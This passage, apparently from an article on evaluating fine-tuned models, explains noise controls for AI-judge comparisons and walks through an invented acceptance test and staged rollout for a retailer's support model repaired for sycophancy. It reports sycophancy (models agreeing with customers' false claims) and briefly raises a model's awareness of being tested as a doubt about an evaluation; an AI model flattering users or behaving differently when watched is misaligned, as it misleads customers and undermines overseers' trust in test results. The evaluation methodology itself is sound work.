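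Kaplan's negative control, in which the same model answers the same questions twice, also measures how often noise alone produces a significant difference. With a correctly calibrated test, this should happen about 5% of the time. On one set of questions, it happened for 2 of 40 model versions and settings (5%). Kaplan also had the AI judge score 600 replies again, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge, but it wouldn't help detect a kind of bad reply that the judge always misses.

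Three other findings affect how an engineer should run such a comparison:

- The same model's score varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, so both versions should run on the same one.
- An average over seven kinds of behaviour showed no clear change in a preliminary run, even though one of them had worsened by about 18 points. Results for each kind should be reported separately.
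- Fine-tuning on *correct* medical advice made a Llama model refuse 19 points fewer harmful requests. An engineer who wants to know whether the content of a repair caused a side effect needs a second model, fine-tuned for just as long on similar data without that content.

By this standard, chance alone doesn't explain the fall in severe flags in OpenAI's replayed tasks. If Astra and Sol were equally likely to receive a flag and the flags were independent, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Replaying more tasks wouldn't settle the doubts about that result, which concern the monitor and the model's awareness of tests.

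### An acceptance test for the support model

The retailer has discarded the probe's clean result and needs a test that the repair didn't shape. Staff who handle complaints run it, and they fix the pass marks before seeing any replies. (All the numbers are invented.)

1. They write 600 scenarios in which a customer gets a policy wrong and 600 in which the customer gets it right. The scenarios cover warranties, discounts, Spanish, and customers who mention their plans without claiming anything. Some contain order numbers and other features of the fine-tuning data, and some don't. The engineers see none of them.
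2. They take 300 recent conversations in which a real customer said something false, cut each one off before the model's answer, and have the model write the next message. These look like live conversations because they were.
3. They connect the model to a copy of the ordering system, have it handle 200 orders that are past the return deadline, and count the return labels it sends. Neither the fine-tuning nor the probe used this record.
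4. They put the 1,200 written scenarios to the original and repaired models twice, on the same server, to see how much each model's results vary. The graders don't know which model wrote which reply.

This produces 5,400 replies to grade, or about 45 hours of reading at half a minute each. The first run gives these results:

| Failure | Original model | Repaired model | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
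| Goes along with a false statement, new scenarios | 187 of 600 | 4 of 600 | At most 6 |
| Contradicts a true statement | 5 of 600 | 9 of 600 | At most 10 |
| Goes along with a false statement, real conversations | 18 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 |
| Sends a return label after the deadline | 41 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 |

Six failures in 600 support a failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence, and ten in 600 support a rate below 3%. Finding no failures in 300 real conversations supports a rate below 1%.

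In the second run, the original model goes along with 179 false statements, down from 187, and contradicts 8 true ones, up from 5. The repaired model's fall from 187 to 4 is therefore far larger than the noise. Its rise from 5 to 9 is not, though it could still be a small side effect of the repair. Anthropic reports something similar for Claude Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more inclined to discourage or lecture people. The retailer can release the repaired model and keep watching for cases where it wrongly contradicts customers.

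It then splits its customers at random into four equal groups for a month. Two groups get the repaired model and two keep the old one. In each group, about 5,000 customers get a policy wrong. The old model misleads about 6% of them, or 300. If one in ten misled customers complains, each group with the old model produces about 30 complaints. If the repaired model misleads 1%, each of its groups produces about 5.

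Comparing the two groups on the old model also shows how much the counts vary by chance. Counts of 34 and 27 would be normal, but 34 and 70 would suggest a fault in the split or the counting, which the retailer would have to find before trusting the comparison between models. If half the customers stay on the old model, it will mislead about 600 of them during the month. To avoid this, the retailer could give everyone the repaired model and compare complaints with the previous month's, though a sale or a holiday could then distort the result.

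The retailer decides in advance to withdraw the repaired model if its two groups produce 20 or more complaints whose transcripts show the model going along with a false statement. If the true rate is 1%, this happens by chance in about one trial in 300. If the repair only halved the flaw, the expected number of these complaints is 30, and the retailer would miss this about 2% of the time. The complaints take another two months to arrive in full, but the ordering system records late return labels on the same day, so the retailer also sets a daily limit on those.

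OpenAI could withdraw its update by restoring the previous version. The retailer's previous version has the flaw, so the retailer needs another fallback, such as passing policy questions to staff. If it has to withdraw the model, the engineers will read the complaints to plan the next repair, and the staff will have to write new scenarios to test that repair.
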